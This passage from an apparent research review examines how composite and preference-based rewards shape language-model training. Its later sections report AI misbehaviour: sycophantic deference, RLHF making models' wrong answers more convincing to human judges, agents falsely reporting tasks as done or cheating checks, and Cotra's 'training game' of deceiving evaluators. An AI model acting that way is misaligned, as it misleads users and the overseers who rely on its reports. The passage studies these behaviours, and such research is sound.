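Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, saw the opposite result in a model that answers questions about documents. They also taught both modes by supervised fine-tuning, with a thinking and a non-thinking response for every example. Under plain GRPO, the model soon answered every question without thinking. They attribute this to how GRPO spreads an output's reward over its tokens, which gives each token in a short output a larger share. Sanyal and colleagues chose Dr. GRPO partly to avoid this kind of length bias, but their published formula still divides by the output's length. If their code did the same, the division could have favored short correct answers.

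How soon a model learns to choose also depends on how the update is weighted. *Thinkless* (2025) trained a model to begin each response with a token that selects short or long reasoning. Giving this token more weight in the update made the model learn to choose between the modes sooner. Too much weight could make it assign a problem to long reasoning before its short answers had time to improve.

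In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterexample to the claim that models learn to discard reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off, rewarding correct answers. Like Sanyal and colleagues, they sampled five outputs per prompt and trained adapters of the same size, but their KL penalty was much weaker. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on competition maths rose from 17% to 43%, and average response length grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words such as "wait" became ten times as frequent per response. The model returned to a way of reasoning that it already used in its thinking mode, as the second explanation would predict, even though it received no reward for length itself.

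Shang and colleagues ran the closest test with known starting rates. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two writing constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave half a point for each. The model tended to learn both constraints when it satisfied them at similar rates before training, but it sometimes learned only the more common one when those rates were far apart. In some of the unequal pairs, the model learned both after the researchers removed partial credit and rewarded only responses that satisfied both.

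## Whether early success on the easy part blocks or helps the hard part

Suppose that after 50 steps a model puts every answer in a box but still gets few of them right. Learning the format first might block further progress. It could use up the signal that would have taught the model to answer correctly, or draw the model towards outputs from which correct answers are difficult to reach. It might also help, for example because a program can only grade answers that it can find. There is evidence for both views. The older evidence, from image classifiers, supports blocking.

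### Shortcuts in image classification

A shortcut is an easy pattern that earns reward in training without the ability the reward was meant to teach. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues built a dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, that contains a shortcut. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class showed a zero with a car and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph for one from the other class did not change their predictions. Neither larger networks nor several standard training remedies helped.

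In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed an explanation called gradient starvation. With the usual loss for two classes, the update from each example is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is how much higher the network scores the correct class than the other. At the start, $m$ is about zero and the factor is about 0.5. Once the easy digit alone has raised $m$ to 5, the factor is about 0.007, which is 75 times smaller. Using the harder photograph as well could raise $m$ further, but the network now gets almost no update towards using it.

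A network that learns an easy feature may never come to use the harder ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied very wide networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the features vary independently within each class and that a single cut-off on one feature separates the classes. They proved that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network depends on that feature alone, even if many others could separate the classes with a more complicated boundary.

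In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the MNIST-CIFAR test with a four-layer network. After ordinary training, the network again relied on the digit. Yunis then trained a new network while preventing it from using the three strongest input directions in each of the first network's weight matrices, and repeated this over many rounds. In the later rounds, swapping the photographs made more than 70% of the predictions wrong. The same kind of network could therefore learn the photograph once it couldn't rely on the digit, which is direct evidence that the easy feature had been blocking the hard one. Changing the optimizer to Muon, which learns weak patterns first in a deep linear network, did not have this effect.

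Yunis also tested whether networks encode information from the photograph without using it. He trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers. The probe was right 65% of the time on five networks from early rounds and 69% on five from late rounds, where guessing would give about 50%. Yunis warns both figures are probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the network and may have learned much of the distinction itself. The result is therefore weak evidence that the early networks encoded anything from the photograph.

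These results apply only in part to composite rewards. In MNIST-CIFAR, a model can get a perfect score from the digit alone. A composite reward scores the hard part separately, so a model with perfect format and no right answers still misses the points for correctness. Once every output in a group gets full points for format, only correctness can make their rewards differ. Gradient starvation more closely matches shortcuts within one component, such as guessing an answer when the checker doesn't require valid working.

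### Stalling on a mediocre output

A policy can also get stuck on partial success when full success would earn more. Shang and colleagues prove this for their simplified policy with a single prompt and unrelated outputs. One output is the best, one is mediocre but earns more than the policy's average reward at the start of training, and the rest are bad. They compare training on these rewards with training in which the mediocre output gets the lowest reward instead.

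With the true rewards, if the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, the best output's probability keeps falling until the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time. Nearly all outputs then earn the same reward, so the gradient almost vanishes.

In the example used earlier, the best output began with a probability of 0.001, and its score grew at a rate of 0.0016. Once the policy has settled on the mediocre output, which is worth 0.8, the best output's advantage is only about 0.2. If its probability has also dropped tenfold, its score grows at a rate of 0.00002, about 80 times more slowly than at the start.

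Let $p$ be the best output's starting probability. Shang and colleagues show that the policy takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ to leave the mediocre output. If the mediocre output instead earns the lowest reward, the policy reaches the best output in time at most on the order of $1/p$. The difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. In the theorem, "arbitrarily long" means that for any delay, some starting probability is low enough to cause it, not that a particular run is stuck for good.

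In simulations of a policy with five outputs, a mediocre output started at 50% probability and the best output at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy moved to the mediocre output first, and it stayed there longer when the best output's starting probability was lower. When the output that started at 50% earned the lowest reward instead, the policy moved straight to the best output.

The result changes if the outputs are related. If raising the mediocre output's score lowers the best one's, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best output. But if the two are similar enough inside the network, and the network represents the best one more strongly, the best output's probability never falls. In that case, lowering the mediocre output's score with a penalty can also hold back the best output, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may then never learn it.

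Learning to write a boxed wrong answer may well help a model learn to write a boxed right one, because the two share the box, the layout and often much of the working. It may help less if the model has only learned to box a bare guess, which has much less in common with a long derivation.

### Half credit or all-or-nothing

Shang and colleagues tested this on language models by adding the same two writing constraints to each of 4,000 prompts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 16 prompts per step and 96 outputs per prompt. They compared a reward of half a point for each constraint satisfied with a reward of one point only for satisfying both.

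For the highlighted unequal pair of constraints, half credit taught the model only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, so the model learned about one constraint on average under either reward. Success with the all-or-nothing reward depended on whether enough fully correct outputs appeared during training. Repeating a run with the same random seed could change the result because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable.

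Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct also stalled on the easier constraint when trained with half credit on an unequal pair. When both constraints started at similar rates, both rewards tended to work well on all three models.

In other unequal pairs, Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned both constraints with half credit. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in one of these pairs and failed in another. Failure was common when the model almost never satisfied both constraints before training. A run produces about 1.5 million outputs, so a model that starts out satisfying both constraints once in a million outputs would do so only once or twice during the run if its rate didn't improve.

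Unequal starting rates are therefore not enough to predict a stall. In the earlier illustration, where each component has its own parameter, the easy component never blocks the hard one, though the model learns the hard one more slowly. A model can learn less from half credit than from all-or-nothing credit only if the constraints interact, either through the network's shared weights or through how GRPO scales their combined score.

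### When a component's score falls

An easy component can also make a hard one worse than it was at the start. Lu and Jiang derive a condition for this from the idealized KL-regularized step, which multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Here $s(y)$ is the output's total score and $\eta$ is the size of the step. For a small step, the new probability is approximately

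$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})],$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average total. Outputs with above-average totals become more likely. To find the change in the average of one component, $r_m$, multiply each change in probability by that component's score and add up the results:

$$\Delta \bar{r}_m \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\,r_m(y) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

A component of the reward improves when its covariance with the total reward is positive, meaning that outputs that score well on the component also tend to have high totals. If the covariance is negative, the component gets worse even though the total reward rises. Lu and Jiang average this covariance over prompts and show that, under mild conditions, this relationship also holds for the clipped updates that GRPO uses.

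Suppose a policy writes two outputs equally often.

| Output | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

With two equally likely outputs, the covariance is a quarter of the difference in accuracy times the difference in total, or 0.25 × 1 × (−0.6) = −0.15. The law predicts that a step of size 0.5 will lower accuracy by 0.075. The exact update multiplies the odds of the wrong output by $e^{0.3}$, which lowers accuracy from 50% to 42.6%. After ten such steps, accuracy is below 5%, while the average total has risen from 1.5 to about 1.77. If accuracy had a weight above 1.6, the correct output would have the higher total, and training would raise accuracy instead.

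For a weighted sum of components, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m\,\text{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

A reward component's own variance always favours improving that component, but the variance is small when success is rare. An all-or-nothing component that the policy satisfies 1% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, compared with 0.21 for one that it satisfies 30% of the time. Negative correlations with other components can therefore easily outweigh the variance of a rarely satisfied component. The signs of these correlations can also change during training, because they depend on the model's current outputs, so accuracy may improve at first and get worse later.

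If a reward has just two all-or-nothing components, each worth one point, a correct output always scores at least one point in total and an incorrect one at most one. The covariance between correctness and the total therefore can't be negative, so under this law correctness should never fall. Yet it fell early in Liu and colleagues' maths runs, which rewarded correctness and length in this way. Something outside the idealized step must have caused the fall. A likely cause is that outputs share the network's weights, so an update that shortens answers to easy problems also shortens answers to problems that need long working.

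Lu and Jiang's runs scored accuracy, conciseness and clarity, so the last two together could outweigh accuracy. On one of their three models, a method that balances the sizes of the components' gradients quickly led to short, clear answers at the expense of accuracy. On another, fixed weights and a method that adjusts weights during training both had the same result. Other methods kept accuracy high but did poorly on one or both of the other scores. This happened even though the components' gradients didn't conflict by the usual measures.

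Lu and Jiang's remedy, covariance targeted weight adaptation (CTWA), monitors each component's covariance with the training signal and changes the weights to keep it positive. On the two models with the worst interference, CTWA was slightly less accurate than the most accurate method at step 500 but did well on all three scores. The covariance law alone doesn't explain why Qwen3-1.7B-Base avoided the problem even with simpler methods. Lu and Jiang suggest that in some networks, different tokens' contributions to the gradient cancel out.

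### A search agent that earned more and answered worse

The accuracy of Verma's search agent rose along with its reward for a time, then fell. The reward added four behaviour scores to a score for overlap with the reference answer, and the behaviour scores counted even when the answer was wrong.

| Step | Training reward | Exact match on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% |
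| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% |

At step 1,000, the agent scored about 88% for support from the retrieved text and made roughly one search per question, so its behaviour looked good. Verma says reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but accuracy, measured by exact match, had already fallen by step 1,000. At step 1,302, the outputs exceeded the length limit and were cut off. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit wasn't the main cause.

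The size of the seven-point drop is uncertain because Verma's project at first scored checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. That gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way on a single dataset. An average over six datasets of that size would still have a margin of about six points, which is nearly as large as the drop.

Verma's solution was to make the behaviour scores depend on correctness. If $f$ is the overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the sum of the behaviour scores, the new reward is

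$$f + f\,\sigma(f)\,b, \qquad \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

The behaviour score contributes nothing when there is no overlap, 31% of its value at an overlap of 0.5, and 73% at a perfect overlap. Verma gives two reasons for this gradual form. The more convincing one is that a partly correct answer with good support earns slightly more than the same answer without it, so the agent has a reason to use evidence before it can answer perfectly. The other is that the gradual form keeps the reward differentiable, which policy gradient methods don't need because they use only the reward's value.

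Three of the four behaviour scores in the formula are penalties. As a side effect, an agent whose answer has no overlap receives no extra penalty, even after many wasted searches.

Verma reports that the agent stopped giving up accuracy to gain behaviour points, and that it did worse in a comparison run without the correctness condition. It is unclear how much accuracy improved, because two evaluations of the best agent trained with this reward, each using 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy.

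The behaviour scores were partly a distraction, but they also helped. When Verma removed them entirely, the run collapsed, with the agent searching repeatedly without giving better answers, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Verma's explanation is that several different scores rarely stop distinguishing between outputs at the same time, so some gradient remains when overlap no longer provides any. This gradient can keep a run going, but an update based on search costs doesn't necessarily improve the answers.

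### Changing the reward during training

Another option is to reward the parts at different times, which researchers call a reward curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025), a robot-control study, leaves the easy part for later. It first rewards only the task itself, then adds secondary goals such as small movements. A simulated robot can keep its movements small by standing still, so that goal is the part of the reward most open to exploitation.

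The experiments covered 15 simulated control tasks, with two training algorithms, two weights on the secondary goal, and four random seeds. The two-stage curriculum matched or beat training on the full reward in almost every comparison. On tasks such as making a simulated walker run, the robot trained on the full reward sometimes learned nothing about the task and got most of its reward for making small movements. The curriculum made little difference on tasks where small movements already helped, such as balancing a pole, and none where the robot couldn't learn the task in the first stage.

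In a harder test, a mobile robot had to reach a target location without hitting obstacles. Its secondary goals were to move smoothly, keep to a set speed and stay near a planned path. The curriculum helped more as the weight on these secondary goals increased. With one of the two algorithms, the robot kept a high success rate at every weight tested.

Freitag and colleagues also checked what carried over between the stages. Resetting the network's weights at the switch removed much of the benefit on the three control tasks they examined, while deleting the stored experience mattered mainly for the mobile robot. Phasing in the secondary goals gradually worked about as well as adding them all at once. This is good evidence that an easy component can block a hard one if both are available from the start, and that learning the hard one first can prevent it. But Freitag and colleagues also mention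 an earlier study of autonomous trucks in which a three-stage curriculum was largely ineffective.

Starting with partial credit can help when training language models. Shang and colleagues cite *RL Grokking Recipe* (2026), which studied models that almost never produced a fully correct output. These models performed better when they were given partial credit first and then all-or-nothing rewards than when they were given all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

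Training with partial credit before switching to an all-or-nothing reward can help with the hard part by making full successes more common. If a model satisfies an easy constraint 30% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, independently, it satisfies both 0.3% of the time. If partial credit first brings the easy constraint close to 100%, the model satisfies both about 1% of the time, so full successes are about three times as common when the all-or-nothing reward begins. The switch also removes the reward for satisfying the easy constraint alone, which reduces the incentive to stop there.

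The two curricula suit different problems. The robot could find the hard behaviour without help, but pursuing the secondary goals kept it from doing so. The language models rarely succeeded fully, so they needed a reward for partial progress.

### What decides whether the easy part blocks or helps

Whether early success blocks the hard part depends first on whether the model can earn reward for the easy part alone. Models earned credit for meeting a single writing constraint, searching well or standing still, all without doing the hard part. Rewarding the easy part only when the hard part also succeeds prevents this, but then the model needs some chance of full success before training. If all its answers are wrong, Verma's correctness condition removes the behaviour scores as well, and the model has nothing to learn from.

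When the easy part earns reward on its own, whether early success helps or blocks the hard part depends on whether the two parts share skills. Clay and colleagues gave a model credit for each step of a maths problem, even if it didn't finish the problem. This helped, since each step was also part of a full solution. By contrast, a robot that earns the easy part of its reward by standing still can't run while it does so.

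The easy and hard parts of a reward can share more skills on some prompts than on others. A length limit may do no harm on an easy problem, where the model's extra text is mostly repetition, but make a difficult problem unsolvable. The same easy part can therefore help on some prompts and block progress on others within a single training run.

Whether learning to box answers helps a model learn to get them right depends partly on the grading program. It helps if the program accepts only boxed answers. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers right and boxes 30% of its outputs, independently. Only 3% of its outputs earn the point for correctness at first, but 10% do once it boxes every answer. Its correct reasoning is then rewarded more often, even though the reasoning hasn't improved. If the program also accepts answers outside a box, boxing doesn't make correct answers more likely to be rewarded,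 and the model can earn the format point without getting better at arithmetic.

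## The case that approval-seeking is learned before competence

A program can find a box or compare two numbers, but it can't judge whether an essay is sound or a research plan is any good. For tasks like these, the reward usually comes from people, or from a model that has learned to predict what people prefer. The easy part may then be looking good to the evaluator, and the hard part doing the work well. If training picks up easy parts first, models should learn to win approval before they gain competence, meaning performance on the real task by a measure that presentation can't sway. The argument has four steps:

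1. Evaluators reward outputs that look good to them, and these aren't always the good ones.
2. Looking good often takes little more than responding to cues in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and writing confidently.
3. Doing the work well takes skills that the model doesn't yet have.
4. Training therefore raises approval sooner than competence.

How much evaluators reward appearance depends on how the reward is designed, as in the third explanation. A developer who can also score correctness could reward approval only when the answer is right, just as Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in right answers. This step in the argument fails where evaluators can check the work thoroughly, because bad work then no longer looks good to them.

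Looking good could be easy to learn because it is simple. A model can agree with a user in much the same way about history or tax law, while the right answer is different each time. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related argument in *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it. A single goal that applies in every context might have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations. Mallen adds that such systems are far from certain to arise.

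Looking good could also be easy because the model already does it often, as the second explanation requires. But some ways of looking good are neither simple nor common, such as writing a flawed proof that an expert would read and accept. Neither explanation predicts that a model would learn these early in training.

Whether the model lacks the necessary skills depends on how likely it is to succeed before training, which varies by task. A model that already solves 60% of its training problems may have less to learn about solving them than about pleasing a judge. Even if the model does lack the skills, it will learn approval-seeking before competence only if approval can rise without competence. If outputs look better only when they are better, the two rise together.

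### Three behaviours that win approval

"Approval-seeking" covers at least three behaviours, and the argument fits some of them better than others.

Deference means moving an answer towards a view the user has stated, without new evidence. It fits the argument best because the model needs only a cue in the prompt. Researchers usually call it sycophancy, but measure it inconsistently. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring it and pointed out that current research doesn't test how people perceive the responses. A model may therefore score as sycophantic even if no one has shown that its users approve.

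Deference may be several behaviours. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, while a linear rule applied to the network's internal activity separated the modes perfectly. With more dimensions than examples, a linear rule can separate almost any grouping, so the perfect separation may mean little. Their finding that the modes rely on different attention circuitry is better evidence that training could affect each differently.

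Persuasive presentation means making an answer more convincing through its arguments, evidence or layout, whether or not the answer is right. It can work even when the user has no view. It can also take considerable skill, so it isn't obviously easier than doing the task.

A model can also act as if a task were finished when it isn't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user requested was still missing. The agent had most of the skills the task needed but didn't do a final check. Of the misleading claims in the paper's catalogue, 235 (69.3%) overstated the task's success.

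### What preference data reward

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) provides early evidence of deference in models trained on human feedback for helpfulness alone. In each multiple-choice question, a user introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy, and the models tended to give answers that matched it.

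*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on arguments that users said they liked.

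"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences encourage approval-seeking. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had preferred. The model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Evaluators therefore rewarded deference only modestly, and they also rewarded competence, in the form of truthfulness.

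A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 rated a convincing response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false response higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each false response as the best of 4,096 candidates and had not done the same for the corrections, so the results show how often the preference model would favor false responses from a very persuasive model, not an ordinary one.

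The evidence on timing is mixed. During Claude 2's reward training, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to users and repeat their mistakes. But it already did both to some degree at the start, which suggests that pretraining or supervised fine-tuning was part of the cause. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the responses repeated fewer of the users' mistakes. Optimizing for the same preference model can therefore raise or lower deference, depending on the starting model and the method. They tracked sycophancy through training but didn't plot competence beside it, so we can't tell from their results which came first.

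Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later looked at more stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found that base models rarely drop an answer when a user objects, but that every later checkpoint they tested does.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model with rewards from another model of people's judgements. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs, then gave each model ordinary reward training, with nothing in the reward designed to encourage deception.

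People then judged outputs from before and after reward training without knowing which was which. For the passage questions, 35 experienced readers saw the model's choice and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Approval is the share of outputs that people judged correct, and a false positive is a wrong output that they judged correct.

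| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions | General chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent about as long on the outputs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they weren't simply getting careless. But the readers had little chance to check anything, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The programming result rests on only ten students and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

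The models had to learn to persuade. Before reward training, the passage model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, and it sometimes invented nonsensical evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabrications more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the students' tests. Learning to persuade took more than copying a cue from the prompt, which counts against the idea that looking good is always the easy part of a reward.

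The programming reward also had no separate component for full correctness. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, so once the model passed both on nearly every attempt, learning to pass the rest would not have raised its reward. That could explain a lasting gap between approval and correctness, but it gives little evidence about which a model would learn first if the reward included both.

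### Cotra's argument begins with a competent model

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) gives a well-known argument about the incentives human evaluators create. Cotra imagines a company training a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with people judging much of its work. She assumes that companies race ahead with only basic safety measures, and that this kind of training is enough to produce extremely capable systems.

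Evaluators make systematic mistakes, so Alex can sometimes earn more reward by misleading them than by being honest. In Cotra's example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would earn more reward by hiding its discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun. Alex therefore learns to play what she calls the training game, making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and ignoring its evaluators' intentions whenever they conflict with reward. Better evaluators would change which deceptions earn reward, but in her view they wouldn't remove the incentive to deceive unless honesty earned at least as much as deception in every situation.

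This supports the first step, that evaluators reward what looks good to them, but not the conclusion about order. Alex plays the training game because it is already a skilled planner that understands its own training and the psychology of the people judging it. In this story, competence comes before the more sophisticated forms of approval-seeking.

In an appendix to *Without specific countermeasures* that deals more directly with timing, Cotra doubts that early training would give a model lasting honest habits. The argument that it would is that a weak model's tricks would be clumsy, so evaluators would catch and penalise them, and the honesty this taught might last, as it does in most children who learn not to steal. Cotra replies that the model could just as easily acquire some other habit that happened to earn reward early on, and that steady rewards for deception would probably wear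 away an honest one. She also points out that pretraining may already have taught the model what reward is, so it may "latch onto the policy of maximizing reward nearly immediately".

That last possibility is the closest she comes to saying that approval-seeking comes first. But a model can know how to please an evaluator without often doing it. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B never learned to recite even a simple film line, because it didn't recite it before training. If a model knows its evaluators' biases but rarely exploits them, reward training may be slow to reinforce exploiting them.

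Cotra says that experiments could change her mind if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted, in many domains, that a model would do something other than use an ability it had and was rewarded for using. Shang and colleagues did something close to this when they predicted that training could stall on partial success and then saw it happen in language models. Their result is only a small part of the evidence she asks for, but it shows that training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

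### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that, in his experience, AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it reflects a mixture of habits that scored well in training, rather than deliberate sabotage or a single coherent goal.

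His evidence comes mostly from his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from what other users have told him. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new versions. It described this as an "additive approach". When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

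In another setup, the model could stop only after writing a sentence confirming that it had gone through a checklist. It sometimes wrote the sentence without going through the checklist. A lack of ability doesn't easily explain this, or why the model usually admitted unfinished work when Greenblatt asked. For many of his other examples, he says he can't tell whether the cause is misalignment or limited ability.

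Greenblatt expects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reward training. For example, if a grader penalises visible failures but misses omissions, a model gets more reward by skipping the difficult parts and not mentioning it. This fits the first step of the argument, but Greenblatt is inferring it from how finished models behave. He also calls his use unusual, because he often gives the models very difficult tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time.

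The claim that appearance is improving *faster* is harder to support than the claim that there is a gap, because it requires measuring both qualities in at least two models. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mostly to its ability to handle longer texts. He also saw it cheat more, but he had begun giving it tasks that made cheating more likely. These observations don't establish a trend in either direction. Even a clear trend between models wouldn't show what either one learned first during its own training.

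Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. These estimates are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. He also speculated, based on Anthropic's published reports, that the newer Claude Mythos Preview was somewhat but not hugely better. In those reports, it cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, much like earlier models.

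His forecast runs until April 2027, but some measurements have already appeared. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) turned his description into a benchmark, OverclaimBench, and found that agents often left work incomplete and were commonly misleading about it. This is better evidence that the gap is real than one person's experience. It doesn't show whether the gap is shrinking, because that would take repeated measurements on tasks that get harder as the models improve.

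The paper also suggests how overclaiming might develop. On easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it done go together, so the reward doesn't need to distinguish between them. On harder tasks, finishing takes more effort, but claiming to have finished takes as little as before. A model could then learn to do easy work and report it truthfully, and begin to overclaim only when the tasks became too hard for it. In that case, the model would become competent, at least on easy tasks, no later than it learned to seek approval.

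### When good work is the cheaper way to win approval

Approval and competence can grow together, and better work may even be the easiest way to please an evaluator. A simple formula shows when. Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $t$ the chance that an evaluator approves a right answer, and $f$ the chance that the evaluator approves a wrong one. The overall approval rate is

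$$A = ct + (1-c)f.$$

If the model gets more answers right and nothing else changes, approval rises by $t - f$ for each point of correctness. If it makes its wrong answers more convincing, approval rises by $1 - c$ for each point added to $f$.

Suppose half the answers are right. In the table, the weak evaluator approves 41% of wrong answers, the lowest starting rate Wen and colleagues found for passage questions. The other approval rates are invented.

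| Evaluator | $t$ | $f$ | Gain from 10 points more correctness | Gain from 10 points more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 41% | 2.9 points | 5 points |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 9 points | 5 points |

A point of persuasion is worth more than a point of correctness with the weak evaluator and less with the strong one. A strong evaluator is also harder to fool, so the model would need more training to gain those ten points of false positives. If a reliable program does the checking, persuasion gains nothing. But ten points of correctness may take far more training than ten points of persuasion, so the formula gives the value of each improvement but doesn't predict which one the model will learn first.

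Persuasion can also weaken the reward for competence. Suppose the weak evaluator comes to approve 65% of wrong answers while still approving 70% of right ones. Raising the model's accuracy by ten percentage points would then raise its approval rate by only half a point. An early gain in persuasion could therefore block later learning, even in a model that could have become competent. The effect would be smaller if training also made right answers more convincing.

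To help test this reply, Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on true correctness and had people judge a sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passage questions, training did not reward the model for explaining its answers well, and readers often said they were unsure, so better work did little to win approval from people in a hurry. On the programming task, the students became more confident and better calibrated, which suggests that competence is easier to recognise when evaluators can run tests.

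### A gap at the end doesn't reveal the order

A trained model can end up looking better than it is in several ways. It may have learned to win approval early in training and never caught up on the task. Or it may have improved at both until its competence levelled off, and only then learned to exploit the evaluator. Verma's search agent is closer to the second pattern, because its accuracy rose before it fell.

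Wen and colleagues tested their models before and after reward training, so their results are consistent with either order. The models' correctness scores could even have risen and fallen back between the two tests. The evidence from Greenblatt and the overclaiming benchmark comes from finished models, so it reveals even less about timing. To find the order, researchers would need to measure approval and competence on the same tasks at several points in a single training run. They would also need to measure the three forms of approval-seeking separately, since a model might defer to users early but learn to write convincing wrong answers only much later.

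## What training checkpoints show about when deference appears

Some developers release checkpoints from throughout a model's training, which lets researchers measure deference before, during and after preference training. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found that models defer well before any stage that rewards approval. Their results support a rival view, in which deference comes mostly from training text and example responses. When someone in a text says that the answer is B, the text that follows usually treats B as the answer, so a network that predicts text well should make B more probable. SFT would then carry this tendency into conversations with users. As Yao and colleagues point out, Perez and colleagues had already found in 2022 that large pretrained models tend to agree with a user's stated opinion.

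### Planting the model's first answer

It is hard to compare how readily two checkpoints give up an answer if they start with different answers. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the first answer themselves. They measured 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages, each the path from a pretraining run to one released model.

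In one trial, a narrator describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers fill in the assistant's verdict as "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without naming the alternative, or makes a neutral remark. The model responds with a second verdict, which the researchers read from the probabilities it assigns to the two words. The main test uses 240 moral stories, and the researchers check the results at selected checkpoints with 240 factual claims.

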